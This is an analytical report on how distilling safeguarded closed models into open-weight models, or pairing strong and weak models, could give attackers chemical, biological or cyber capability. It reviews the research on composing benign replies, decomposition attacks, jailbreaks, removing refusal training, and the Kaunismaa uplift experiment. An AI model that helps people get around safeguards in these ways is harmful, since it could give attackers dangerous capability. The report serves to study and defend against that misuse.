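# Distilling closed frontier models into open-weight models to gain biological or cyber capability

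## Distillation, open weights and the threat being assessed

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The teacher is usually larger and more capable. Companies usually use distillation to make a model that is small enough to run on a phone or cheap enough to use for routine questions.

The method also works when the teacher model belongs to someone else. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, does not release its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. Others can use the model only through an app or an API, which lets their software send requests and receive replies. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own hardware and train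 it further. A person can therefore collect replies from a strong closed model and train a weaker open-weight model on them, producing an improved model that no company supervises. The worry in biology and cybersecurity is that someone will do this to gain a capability that the closed model's developer tries to withhold.

*Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* (2026) credits distillation to Buciluă and colleagues in 2006 and to Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who trained small networks to match a large network's output probabilities in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush trained translation models on text generated by a teacher model in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2023 chatbots Alpaca and Vicuna among the early language models built this way.

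### What training on outputs does

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, takes a prompt x and the teacher's reply y and adjusts the student's weights so that the student becomes more likely to write y. Chen and colleagues give the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, in one line:

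L(θ) = −E[ log q_θ(y | x) ]

θ is the student's weights, q_θ(y | x) is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's reply y given the prompt x, and E is the average over the collected pairs. The logarithm turns the probability of a whole reply into a sum over its tokens. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.1, that token adds about 2.3 to the loss; at 0.5 it adds about 0.7, and at 1 it adds nothing. No term in the formula depends on whether the reply is true, safe or obtained with permission.

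Developers who own both models can use a richer signal. They can give the student the teacher's probability for every token at each position and train it to match the whole distribution:

L(θ) = E[ Σᵢ KL( p(· | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ q_θ(· | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ) ]

Here, p is the teacher's probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities at position i are from them. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation in machine translation, calls training the student to match these probabilities soft distillation and training it on the teacher's text hard distillation. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) gives an example from image recognition. If a teacher gives high probabilities to several classes for one picture, the student can learn that the picture lies near the border between them, which a single label would not show.

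Customers of closed models can rarely train this way. *Teaching Agents in Their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) points out that it requires the teacher's full distribution and a shared tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), and the strongest closed teachers usually provide neither. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an API option that returned probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens at each position. Some newer models offer less. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a contributor to OpenAI's user forum quoted the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

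Hiding the probabilities makes copying harder but does not prevent it. When the teacher's replies are random draws from its distribution, the expected cross-entropy loss equals the divergence between teacher and student plus a constant that training cannot change. Unlimited replies would therefore push the student towards the same target as the full probabilities, while a limited collection gives a noisier version of that target.

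Imitation has another weakness, which grows with the length of the task. The student is trained only on situations that the teacher reached. When it makes a mistake, it reaches a situation that the data didn't cover, which leads to more mistakes. Ishmam and Marino cite the classic result from imitation learning that, with an error rate of ε per step, the total error over T steps can grow as fast as εT², so doubling the length of a task can quadruple the total error. This probably matters more for cyber operations, which consist of many dependent actions, than for scientific questions that a model can answer in one reply.

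Researchers have found ways to reduce the problem using text alone. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to tell the student's replies from the teacher's, and rewarded the student when its replies passed as the teacher's. Their student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored comparably to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation of chat replies. Chen and colleagues used the student's own earlier replies as examples of what to avoid. Their method matched or beat the earlier one in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained ten times faster. In both projects, the requests were mostly everyday ones and a language model scored the replies, so neither result establishes that a small student can match a frontier teacher on difficult technical work.

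### What a teacher can supply

The simplest data to collect from a closed model is its answers. Training on them teaches the student model facts, formats and how much detail a good reply needs, and can also help it make better use of knowledge it already has. The collector determines which skill the training favours by choosing the questions.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the series of steps a model writes before its answer. A student model can learn a method from these traces, which it may then apply to problems that were not in the distillation data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes traces as a prime target for people who copy models without permission. Developers of closed models often hide them. Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models on Azure, its cloud service, says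 that reasoning tokens are not returned, though customers can request a summary. It also says that attempts to extract the raw reasoning by other means may breach the use policy and lead to suspension. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models do expose the raw chain of thought, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

Agent trajectories go further because they teach a model what to try first, how to read a result and when to change the plan. An agent is a model that works through a task with tools such as a browser or a command line, and its trajectory is the record of its reasoning, tool calls and their results. Ishmam and Marino's experiments on ordinary web tasks suggest how much the written reasoning contributes. Their untrained student model got stuck in a loop in about 97% of attempts. Training on the teacher's actions alone reduced that to about 62.5%,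 while adding the teacher's written thoughts, plans and notes brought it below 20% and raised the success rate to roughly 30%.

A teacher can also grade another model's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, so someone or something has to decide what counts as success. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that checking a simple sum needs no capable grader, whereas judging whether a program has converted an entire codebase correctly needs a very capable one. Grades strengthen what the student already does well some of the time. Grades alone carry little information about a method the student has never tried, but a grader that explains its verdict or corrects the work also provides some of that information. CNAS adds that the stronger model can remove errors and duplicates from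 training data that came from elsewhere.

### Why safeguards do not travel with the capability

Safeguards are the refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and access rules that limit misuse of a model. In refusal training, the developer changes the model's weights by training it to decline harmful requests. The other safeguards operate outside the model. A classifier is a separate program that screens requests or replies, monitoring checks for suspicious patterns of use, and access rules determine who may hold an account.

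Distillation copies only what appears in the collected text. If that text contains helpful replies and no refusals, training on it does not teach the student to refuse. The closed model's classifiers and monitoring run on its developer's servers, so they do not transfer to the student. An open-weight model usually comes with refusal training from its own developer, but anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) trained open models on the replies of a safeguarded closed model, starting from publicly available versions that already did not refuse.

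According to a Frontier Model Forum brief, a student model can keep most of its teacher's coding skill while picking up "little, if any" of its safety training. The brief includes no measurement of this. The claim is plausible when whoever collects the teacher's replies wants that outcome, because the student learns to imitate the replies it is trained on. But the outcome depends on the data, and a student trained on the teacher's refusals would learn to imitate those too. The closed model's safeguards still influence the student by determining which replies the collector receives.

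### Three activities under one name

In public debate, people use "distillation" for activities with different purposes and victims. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes authorised distillation, which happens inside a company or under a permissive licence, from adversarial distillation, which often relies on covert or indirect access and breaks the developer's terms of use. Authorised distillation is common. CNAS mentions that the image-generation company Black Forest Labs distilled its premium model into smaller open-weight ones, and that OpenAI sells customers tools for distilling its models.

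Most of the political attention has gone to companies that copy a rival's general ability. CNAS defines adversarial distillation more narrowly than the Forum does, as large-scale extraction through unauthorised access to American systems for the benefit of a foreign adversary. Its paper deals with the campaigns that American developers attribute to Chinese firms. The complaint is partly commercial. US authorities estimate that the practice costs American laboratories billions of dollars a year in lost revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. LawAI objects that such discussions often assume that distillation is a form of theft.

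The threat to biological and cyber security is that someone uses a closed model to improve one hazardous skill in an open-weight model. Such a person need not want a good general assistant and may need far less data than a company building a competitor. Whether the closed model's owner permitted the copying does not determine whether the resulting model is dangerous. Commercial copying can add to the threat when a commercially valuable skill is also hazardous. The Forum names agentic coding, which bears on cyber attacks, and scientific reasoning, which may bear on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear work. A company that copies a rival's coding ability for business reasons and then publishes the weights could unintentionally raise the level of offensive cyber skill available to everyone.

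### The chain of conditions

Someone gains a usable hazardous capability by this route only if five conditions hold together, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

| Condition | What has to be true | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The person can send enough requests to a stronger closed model before the developer stops them | Developers' and governments' accounts of extraction campaigns |
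| Useful answers | The safeguards let through replies that carry some of the skill | Theory about combining harmless answers; experiments with safeguarded teachers |
| A trainable open model | An open-weight model is strong enough to learn the skill, and the person can afford the training | Experiments on data and model size; developers' tests before release |
| Transfer | Training improves the hazardous task itself, beyond the tasks in the collected data | Controlled comparisons of the same model before and after training |
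| Real-world use | The trained model helps someone achieve a harmful result that they could not otherwise have achieved | Studies with human participants; investigations of incidents |

The campaigns are good evidence that distillers had access to closed models, but they don't reliably show what the student models learned. CNAS considers the threat serious enough to act on now, but concedes that measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same base model twice under identical conditions, with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders have neither the base model nor the data.

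Controlled experiments can make that comparison because the researchers hold both versions of the student. They often report the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between a weak and a strong model that training closes:

PGR = (trained student − untrained student) / (strong model − untrained student)

If the untrained student scores 2, the strong model 7 and the trained student 4, the PGR is 2/5, or 40%. Kaunismaa and colleagues report a PGR of about 40% for hazardous chemistry, with an unrestricted frontier model as the upper reference. Developers sometimes use a helpful-only model, which does not refuse requests, as that reference. The result is direct evidence of transfer in one field. Separate experiments are needed to show whether it extends to biology, where the tacit skills of laboratory work may count for more, or to cyber operations, which involve long chains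 of action. A PGR also compares models only with each other, so a recovery of 40% could leave a would-be attacker well short of a working procedure or be enough to give them one.

Tests before release mainly assess the open model. In malicious fine-tuning, a developer estimates the worst case before publishing the weights by training its own model to have as much hazardous capability as possible. The accuracy of this estimate depends on whether the developer's training data and effort resemble those available to an outsider, including data from a closed teacher model.

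The last two conditions concern uplift, the improvement in a person's or a model's ability to do a harmful task over what they could do without the aid. The relevant quantity for a release decision is marginal risk, the risk that the release adds to what existing tools already allow. A rise in a student model's score therefore needs to be compared with results from the untrained open model and from an ordinary internet search. Kaunismaa and colleagues included baselines of this kind.

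Because the conditions must all hold, moderate doubt about each creates greater doubt about the whole chain. If every condition had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, they would all hold about one time in three. That estimate is for a single attempt, but many people can try. Anyone who succeeds can share the resulting weights with others, who can then use them without access to the closed model and without doing the training themselves.

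If a step in distillation fails, that also does not make the closed model safe, since an attacker who can defeat its safeguards directly does not need a student model. Kaunismaa and colleagues describe defeating safeguards directly as the standard way to obtain harmful instructions today. However, an attacker who relies on the closed model must get past its safeguards again for each new request, and its developer can fix a weakness or close an account. Once trained, an open-weight student works without the closed model, whose developer cannot correct or withdraw the student.

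## Theory and experiments on combining models that are each safe

A closed model's safeguards usually judge one request or reply at a time, so they can miss replies that are each harmless but add up to something harmful. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) compares this problem to a loophole in Isaac Asimov's robot fiction. Several robots, none of which may harm a person, each carry out a step that looks innocent, and together the steps poison someone.

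### Why approving each reply does not make the set safe

Glukhov and colleagues define censorship as a provider's restriction of the text that enters or leaves a model. If P is the set of texts the provider permits, a censorship mechanism f works as follows:

f(x) = x if x is in P; otherwise f(x) = x′, a permitted substitute such as a refusal

The rule that defines P can be syntactic, such as a list of banned words, or semantic, such as a ban on instructions for illegal acts. Safeguards against hazardous knowledge are mostly semantic because they have to classify text by its meaning.

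The paper proves two limits on semantic censorship. One follows from Rice's theorem, which establishes that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour falls into a given class (except for trivial classes that contain every behaviour or none). So no filter can sort all programs correctly into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, and the paper acknowledges that it does not strictly apply to real ones. The theorem also does not rule out a filter that sorts most programs correctly, which may be enough in practice.

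The other limit holds for texts of bounded length. If the model can rewrite its reply in any reversible code, and the user may know a code the filter does not, then any harmless-looking reply could be an encoded harmful one. A filter that must never pass an encoded harmful text therefore has to block every reply. This result assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes and that the filter sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues did not study filters that check inputs and outputs together, and they say this proof would not cover such filters.

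Their argument about composition is more relevant to distillation because it requires no disguise. They write a harmful text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a permissible part and S is the structure that joins the parts. A user can ask for the parts in separate conversations. The filter then sees each part but never sees S, which exists only in the user's head or on the user's computer. A more accurate filter would not help, because its verdict that each part is harmless is already correct.

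The argument holds only if the user knows S and knows which parts to ask for. In the paper's example, a model that will print single letters supplies every component of every harmful text, but only someone who already has the text can put the letters in order. Composition is therefore a threat where the parts are hard to make and easy to join. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and user monitoring, and should not expect a better classifier to solve it.

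### Measuring how much a set of replies reveals

A yes-or-no verdict on each reply says nothing about how much the replies reveal together. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, replace the verdict with a quantity. They separate two kinds of adversary. A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden text and either succeeds or fails. An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question, and succeeds to the extent that the replies make the right answer seem more likely. The paper calls the second kind of success impermissible information leakage:

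leakage = p_after × log( p_after / p_before )

p_before and p_after are the probabilities the adversary assigns to the right answer before and after reading the replies. The logarithm alone would score a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% the same as a rise from 10% to 90%, since both are ninefold. Multiplying by the final probability gives about 0.02 for the small rise and about 2 for the large one, using natural logarithms. Leakage is zero if the adversary already knew the answer, so the quantity measures marginal risk. It also excludes replies that make the adversary confident of a harmless wrong answer, which a standard measure of shared information would count.

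A safeguard meets the paper's standard, called (k, ε)-information censorship, if no set of k questions can produce an expected leakage above ε, whichever adversary asks them from a specified class. Checking every possible set of k questions quickly becomes impractical. The paper therefore asks what a provider can guarantee by limiting the leakage of each reply separately to ε, and proves that

total leakage over k requests ≤ kε + D

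D measures how much the replies depend on one another. It is zero if, given the answer the adversary is looking for, the replies are independent or fully determined.

Suppose that D is zero and each reply may leak at most 0.01. After 200 requests, the formula guarantees only that the total leakage is at most 2, which is roughly the amount that would move someone from 10% to 90% confidence. The true leakage may be far lower if the replies repeat each other or miss the point, but the provider can no longer rule out a total near 2. Judging replies one at a time can therefore bound what a set of them reveals, as long as each reply is held to a numerical limit and the number of requests is small. To keep the total bound fixed, the provider has to lower the limit per reply in proportion to the number of requests it expects.

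Privacy research went through a similar change, which the paper treats as an example to follow. Data holders believed that removing names from a dataset protected the people in it, until researchers identified individuals by combining the remaining attributes with outside information. The field then developed differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect a published answer.

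Limits of this kind cost honest users something. The paper describes a simple mechanism that returns the model's real reply with probability t and otherwise returns an uninformative text, such as an empty one:

t = min( 1, ε / L )

L is the largest expected leakage that any single request could produce. If L is 0.5 and the provider allows 0.05, then t, the chance that a user gets a real answer, is 0.1. The expected usefulness of every request the mechanism covers also falls to a tenth. A more general theorem, which applies to any mechanism that keeps within the limit, implies that an honest user can learn a great deal only if their question is largely separate from the forbidden one, or if the replies push an adversary towards permissible conclusions. The limit therefore mostly hinders people whose legitimate work is close to the hazard, such as researchers who study dangerous pathogens to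 stop them.

These theorems assume that the provider can list the forbidden questions and answers, describe what adversaries already believe, and calculate the worst leakage over all possible requests, which is a lot to assume about a general-purpose model. They also assume that the safeguard handles each conversation without knowledge of the others, so they do not cover monitoring that follows one user across many requests.

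Glukhov and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They kept only questions that a safety classifier flagged. A small open model put about six subquestions per item to Llama 3.1 70B, which had filters on its inputs and outputs. With Mistral 7B as the small model, average leakage was 0.95 in biology and 0.48 in chemistry, compared with 0.43 and 0.32 for an automated jailbreak, which searches for a prompt that gets past a model's refusals. The subquestions leaked more than the jailbreak by a statistically significant margin in three of four comparisons, all except chemistry with Mistral 7B. The filters raised about 0.3 flags per question when the small model was Mistral 7B and fewer when it was an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

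The test shows that information passed through the filters, but it is weak evidence of danger. It measured a small model's confidence in one of the answers to a multiple-choice question, and it had no control in which the small model answered its own subquestions. The answers may also have been too easy to get directly. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) found that two versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, so a person with access to those models would have had no reason to split the questions up. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) estimated that attacks on seven models took about a thousand queries when attackers could see only the model's answers, about a hundred when they could also see token probabilities, and a few dozen when they could see its full reasoning.

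### Pairing a strong model with a weak one

The theory treats the closed model as the only source of help, but in practice an adversary can also use less capable open-weight models for the parts that the closed model refuses. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested this arrangement in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*. They argue that many malicious tasks split into subtasks that are hard but benign and subtasks that are easy but malicious. The adversary can give the hard subtasks to a frontier model, which has no reason to refuse them, and the easy ones to a weak model that will do them. This works without either model malfunctioning and without a jailbreak of the frontier model.

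In their formal version, an adversary has a set of models and a test for whether an output meets the malicious goal. At each turn, the adversary looks at everything produced so far, picks a model and writes a prompt. The adversary wins if an output passes the test before the turns run out. The conference version by Jones and colleagues (2025) defines a model as safe for a task if it fails to do the task by itself, which is how developers have traditionally tested models.

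The experiments covered four families of tasks:

- Writing programs that work but contain a deliberate security flaw (300 cases)
- Making explicit images of adults in specified scenes (300 captions)
- Writing short hacking scripts (130 cases)
- Writing social media posts that would lower particular users' opinion of a politician (100 single users and 100 pairs)

For the flawed programs and the images, the researchers decided in advance how to divide the work. For the scripts and the posts, the weak model proposed related harmless tasks, the frontier model solved them, and the weak model then attempted the original task with those solutions in its prompt.

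The frontier models were three versions of Claude 3 for text and DALL-E 3 for images. The weak models were three sizes of Llama 2 and two Mistral models for text, and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for images. Each weak model was also tested alone, once with the whole task in a single prompt and once with the task divided as it was for the pair. The second condition separates the benefit of dividing the task from the benefit of adding a stronger model. The table gives success rates in per cent for selected pairs.

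| Task | Weak and strong model | Weak alone, one prompt | Weak alone, divided task | Strong alone, best result | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs | Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus | 2.0 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Flawed programs | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 24.3 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 49.7 |
| Flawed programs | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 25.3 | 16.3 | 0.0 | 31.3 |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | Stable Diffusion 1.5 and DALL-E 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 30.0 |
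| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus | 10.8 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 21.5 |
| Manipulative posts, one user | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 47.3 | 68.0 | 0.0 | 71.7 |
| Manipulative posts, two users | Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus | 17.7 | 25.3 | 0.0 | 33.7 |

The clearest case is Llama 2 70B combined with Claude 3 Opus. Each model alone would have passed a safety test for writing flawed programs, but together they succeeded in writing them more than 40% of the time. A developer that tested only its own model would have missed this, however careful the test. The result also implies that a model that was harmless at release can become dangerous later, when someone releases a better model to combine it with. Jones and colleagues therefore want developers to keep testing combinations for as long as a model is in use.

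Other results are less impressive. Mistral 7B wrote flawed programs in about a quarter of cases without help, so by the paper's own definition it was not safe for many of these tasks. Mixtral 8x7B gained only six percentage points from Claude 3 Opus, and with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, it did no better than it did alone. For posts aimed at a single user, dividing the task raised Mistral 7B's success by about 21 points, and using the frontier model added fewer than four more, which is within the margin of error. The frontier model helped more when the posts had to work on two users at once. This fits the paper's view that a strong second model matters more as the task gets harder, but one comparison is weak evidence.

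The refusal rates support the proposed explanation. The Claude models refused nearly all the requests for flawed programs, while most of the open models complied but lacked the skill to succeed. One exception, Llama 2 13B, refused more than 80% of the time even when given a frontier model's work, and pairs that included it succeeded in at most 4% of cases. Refusal training in the weak model can therefore block the combination until someone removes that training.

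GPT-4 judged the programs and scripts. It also simulated the social media users, whose histories came from accounts in a Russian disinformation operation. The researchers labelled the images themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one. They generated the programming and hacking tasks with Claude 3 Opus and admit that some of them struggled to judge the code without a model's help. Every program or script had to fit in a single file. None of the tasks involved biology or required an agent to keep working against a real target. The researchers also didn't try hard to jailbreak the frontier models, and jailbreaking might have worked better than pairing for some tasks.

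The newest of these models date from early 2024, but later systems still have the problem. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gave seven agents harmful tasks, either whole or as a series of benign subtasks. Splitting the tasks raised completion rates by 25.3 to 76.2 percentage points. The remaining failures were usually due to agents being unable to operate the services involved, and seldom due to safeguards. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) tested agents built on five underlying models, using add-on skills that can be benign separately but malicious in combination. The outcome depended largely on how well the model could connect one skill's output to the next, although safety behaviour interrupted some attempts.

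*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports contrasting results for well-trained models. It divided work among specialised agents and measured how often the system completed harmful tasks. The rate was at most 3% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Claude Sonnet 4 in every arrangement, whereas splitting the work between two specialists raised it from 9% to 40% for Qwen3-VL and from 27% to 42% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. The two sets of results are probably compatible. In this study the system spread a harmful task across agents, and a well-trained model could apparently still recognise it. There was much less to recognise in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, because the pieces were already benign before any agent received them.

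### Whether a search engine would do

If the subtasks given to the frontier model are benign, their answers may already be on the web. A person could look them up, or copy a standard program from a public code library, and pass the result to the weak model. The frontier model would then save time but add no capability. In the leakage formula, p_before should therefore be the adversary's confidence after a good search. A study that leaves out the search will overstate the leakage.

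The baselines in Jones and colleagues answer only part of this objection. They show that the weak model could not do the benign work and that dividing the task was usually not enough, but they do not include a person, a search engine or a weak model with web access. Jones and colleagues reply indirectly, arguing that combining models helps an adversary in two situations: when the misuse has to run automatically, so that no human can step in on each case, and when the models can do things that no human can. The first point has become somewhat weaker since 2024, because open-weight agents can now search the web automatically too. The second concerns models stronger than the ones in the experiments.

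Brown and colleagues took the objection seriously enough to build a test around it. They report that web searches and open-weight models without refusals can solve most existing safety tasks, and they criticise the datasets of both Glukhov and Jones as poor stand-ins for realistic misuse. Their own measure subtracts what the weak model can do directly:

misuse uplift = success rate of the attack − success rate of the weak model alone

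The researchers generated 4,800 candidate questions in biology and others in cybersecurity. They kept the questions that three strong models answered identically, that Claude Sonnet refused, and that two weaker open models usually got wrong. Only 50 biology questions remained. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, because it refused almost all the rest, and the best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model broke the questions into parts and asked GPT-5 about those, the two models together answered 45.3% correctly, and an improved version of the method reached 50.6%. The small model alone scored close to random guessing.

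Splitting the questions helped most against the models with the strongest safeguards. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 64.7% of the questions directly, and jailbreaks worked better on it than splitting did. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the subquestions, and across models, the attack tended to succeed more when the model answered more subquestions. These results, from newer models and in biology, support the central claim of Jones and colleagues that a person gains more by asking for benign pieces when a developer makes the forbidden answer harder to obtain directly.

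The evidence is still limited. Fifty multiple-choice questions are a small sample, and the researchers relied on agreement between models instead of an expert to determine the right answers. The weak model scored low partly because they kept questions that such models got wrong. They did not remove questions that a web search could answer, so the test rules out the weak model as the source of the gain but does not fully rule out the search engine.

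The objection is therefore strong for textbook facts and routine code, and weaker for work that has to fit a particular case. After a search, someone still has to pick out the relevant documents, reconcile them and adapt them. A frontier model can do that work too, which matters most to a person who could not do it alone. Studies with human participants are needed to measure how much of the remaining difficulty it removes. The answer will also change as open models improve. Many of the single-file programs that Llama 2 failed to write would probably be easy for an open-weight model of 2026, so a closed model would help only with harder tasks.

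### From combining answers to training on them

Jones and colleagues left every model's weights unchanged. The weak model read the frontier model's solutions in its prompt and retained nothing afterwards, so each new task required new requests to the frontier model. Jones and colleagues suggest that future adversaries might fine-tune an open model to exploit a particular frontier model, but those adversaries would still need the frontier model during the task. Kaunismaa and colleagues instead combined the models during training, so the adversary needs only the open model to carry out the harmful task.

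Success is harder to achieve through distillation. When two models work as a pair, the weak model gets help with the exact task it is working on, whereas a student model has to learn a skill from a fixed set of replies and apply it to tasks they did not cover. The 42.7% success rate of Llama 2 70B with Claude 3 Opus therefore does not predict how well Llama 2 70B would do after training on Claude's replies. It could do worse because the help is no longer specific to the task, or better because it has thousands of examples to learn from instead of the few in its prompt.

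The theory of leakage partly applies to distillation. Glukhov and colleagues prove that processing a set of replies cannot increase the information they contain about a forbidden answer, and training is a form of processing. But an open model also has knowledge from its original training, some of which it uses badly. For example, benign replies that teach it to reason more carefully about chemistry could help it reach a hazardous answer that none of the replies contained. A provider that checked each reply for hazardous content would not find any.

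When the models are combined at the time of use, the number of requests k in the leakage bound rises with every new task. If a student model is trained instead, k stays fixed at the number of requests used to collect the training data, and the student's owner can then ask it any number of hazardous questions. The closed model's monitors can detect the collection while it is under way, but not the later use of the student.

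## The experiment on training open models with safeguarded answers

Distillation makes an open-weight model more dangerous if training on a safeguarded model's answers also improves the student at tasks the safeguarded model refuses. Kaunismaa and colleagues tested this for chemical weapons in January 2026 and presented the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Four of the six authors worked at Anthropic, which developed the main teacher model, and one of them, Erik Jones, had led the earlier experiments on combining models. The team chose chemical weapons partly because Anthropic had already built safeguards against the exact tasks in the test. One small mistake can also ruin a chemical procedure, so an answer must meet a high standard to be useful.

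### Training on harmless answers

The main teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its usual safeguards. The researchers had it write 5,000 questions about harmless chemistry and answer them in detail, which produced about 9.7 million tokens. They then used this text for supervised fine-tuning of four open-weight students with 8 to 72 billion parameters: Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the students eight chemical-weapons tasks that Anthropic researchers had written earlier to test safeguards, and compared the answers with those of the original models.

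Hazardous instructions left in the training data could have caused the gain, in which case a better filter might have removed it. The researchers therefore had Claude rate each substance three times for its potential use in chemical weapons, on a scale from 1 to 5, and dropped any that averaged above 2. A real attacker would have no reason to do this. The remaining substances are "harmless" in the judgement of Claude, which rated each one separately.

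The students were open models that other people had already altered to stop them from refusing requests. Such alterations can damage a model, so the training might only have repaired that damage. Kaunismaa and colleagues checked this on 20 benign chemistry tasks, scored from 0 to 8. The original Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.87, the altered version 0.81 and the trained version 1.41, so the gain from training was ten times the loss from the alteration.

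### Averaging the gap recovered

The headline figure is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the gap that training closes, averaged over the tasks:

average PGR = (PGR₁ + PGR₂ + … + PGR_K) / K

where K is the number of tasks. Suppose that on one task the untrained student scores 2, the strong model 4 and the trained student 3. The PGR is 50%. On a second task the scores are 1, 4 and 1.6, so the PGR is 20% and the average is 35%. Each task counts equally, but a gain of one point is worth more on a task where the gap is small.

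The researchers counted only tasks on which the strong model beat the untrained student by at least four standard errors, because a very small gap would make the ratio meaningless. The average therefore leaves out any task on which the open model had already caught up.

The strong model was again Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with its refusals circumvented, because the researchers had no version without safeguards. If circumventing the refusals had made Claude's answers worse, the gap between the weak and strong models would have looked too small and the PGR too large. On the 20 benign tasks, Claude scored 2.85 with the circumvention method and 2.75 without it, which suggests that the method did not make its answers worse.

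### Replacing keywords with comparisons

Anthropic's earlier work had graded answers with rubrics, which list technical keywords that often appear in good responses to a task. An answer's score is the share of those keywords it contains. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that an answer could score well while putting its steps in a physically impossible order. Rubrics also treat all mistakes alike, although one may slightly reduce the yield and another may destroy the product.

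Their replacement, called anchored comparison, uses Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. For each task, the researchers collected reference answers, or anchors, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 and identified three or four subgoals that all the anchors addressed. The judge compares the tested answer with an anchor on each subgoal, looking at technical accuracy, detail and whether the steps fit together. The final score averages the differences over subgoals and anchors and runs from 0 to 8, where 4 means the answer is as good as the anchors. The anchors need not be correct, because they serve only as a fixed point of comparison.

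The team validated the method in three ways:

- Chemical-weapons experts hired through Surge AI, a data company, compared 120 pairs of answers to four of the tasks. Anchored comparison picked the same answer as the experts in 88% of cases and the rubrics did so in 75%. Simply choosing the longer answer agreed with the experts 72% of the time.
- GPT-4.1 planted realistic mistakes in good answers. Anchored comparison caught 50.9% of them and lowered the score accordingly, compared with 10.5% for the rubrics.
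- Both methods graded published, expert-checked procedures for benign chemistry. Anchored comparison gave these 4.6 on average, above Claude's answers (2.6) and those of Llama 3.3 70B (0.8). The rubrics gave the published procedures about 40%, the same as Llama, and gave Claude 82%.

The last test probably makes rubrics look worse than they are, as the researchers admit, because the published procedures were research-level work, and the models that supplied the keywords often got it wrong. But rubrics also did poorly in the expert comparison. The researchers checked whether larger score differences went with stronger expert preferences, and the rank correlation was 0.32 for rubrics, 0.43 for answer length alone and 0.54 for anchored comparison.

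Anchored comparison is therefore the better measure, but it is far from reliable. It missed about half the planted mistakes, including more than a quarter of the most obvious ones. Surge AI reported that the judge sometimes made numerical errors and was too lenient with answers it had already rated higher. The expert study also provides less evidence about the training effect than its size suggests, because only 18 of the 120 pairs compared an answer from an untrained Llama with one from a trained Llama, the comparison needed to measure uplift.

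Answer length could also have distorted the results, since both methods tend to favour longer answers. The researchers estimated that, on one task, doubling the length of Llama's answers alone could have produced an apparent recovery of 44%, more than the main result. In every experiment on trained models except the one on the amount of data, they therefore aimed for answers of about 6,200 characters and discarded any that were more than 1,000 characters longer or shorter.

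### How much of the gap training closed

Training on Claude's harmless answers improved all four students on the weapons tasks. Measured by anchored comparison, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8% of the gap, the most of any student, and Llama 3.1 8B recovered 24.7%, the least. The gains were larger when measured with rubrics, including 61.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. But the rubrics' keywords came from another Claude model's answers, so a student trained on Claude's writing may have picked up the expected vocabulary faster than the chemistry, which makes the 38.8% figure safer to use.

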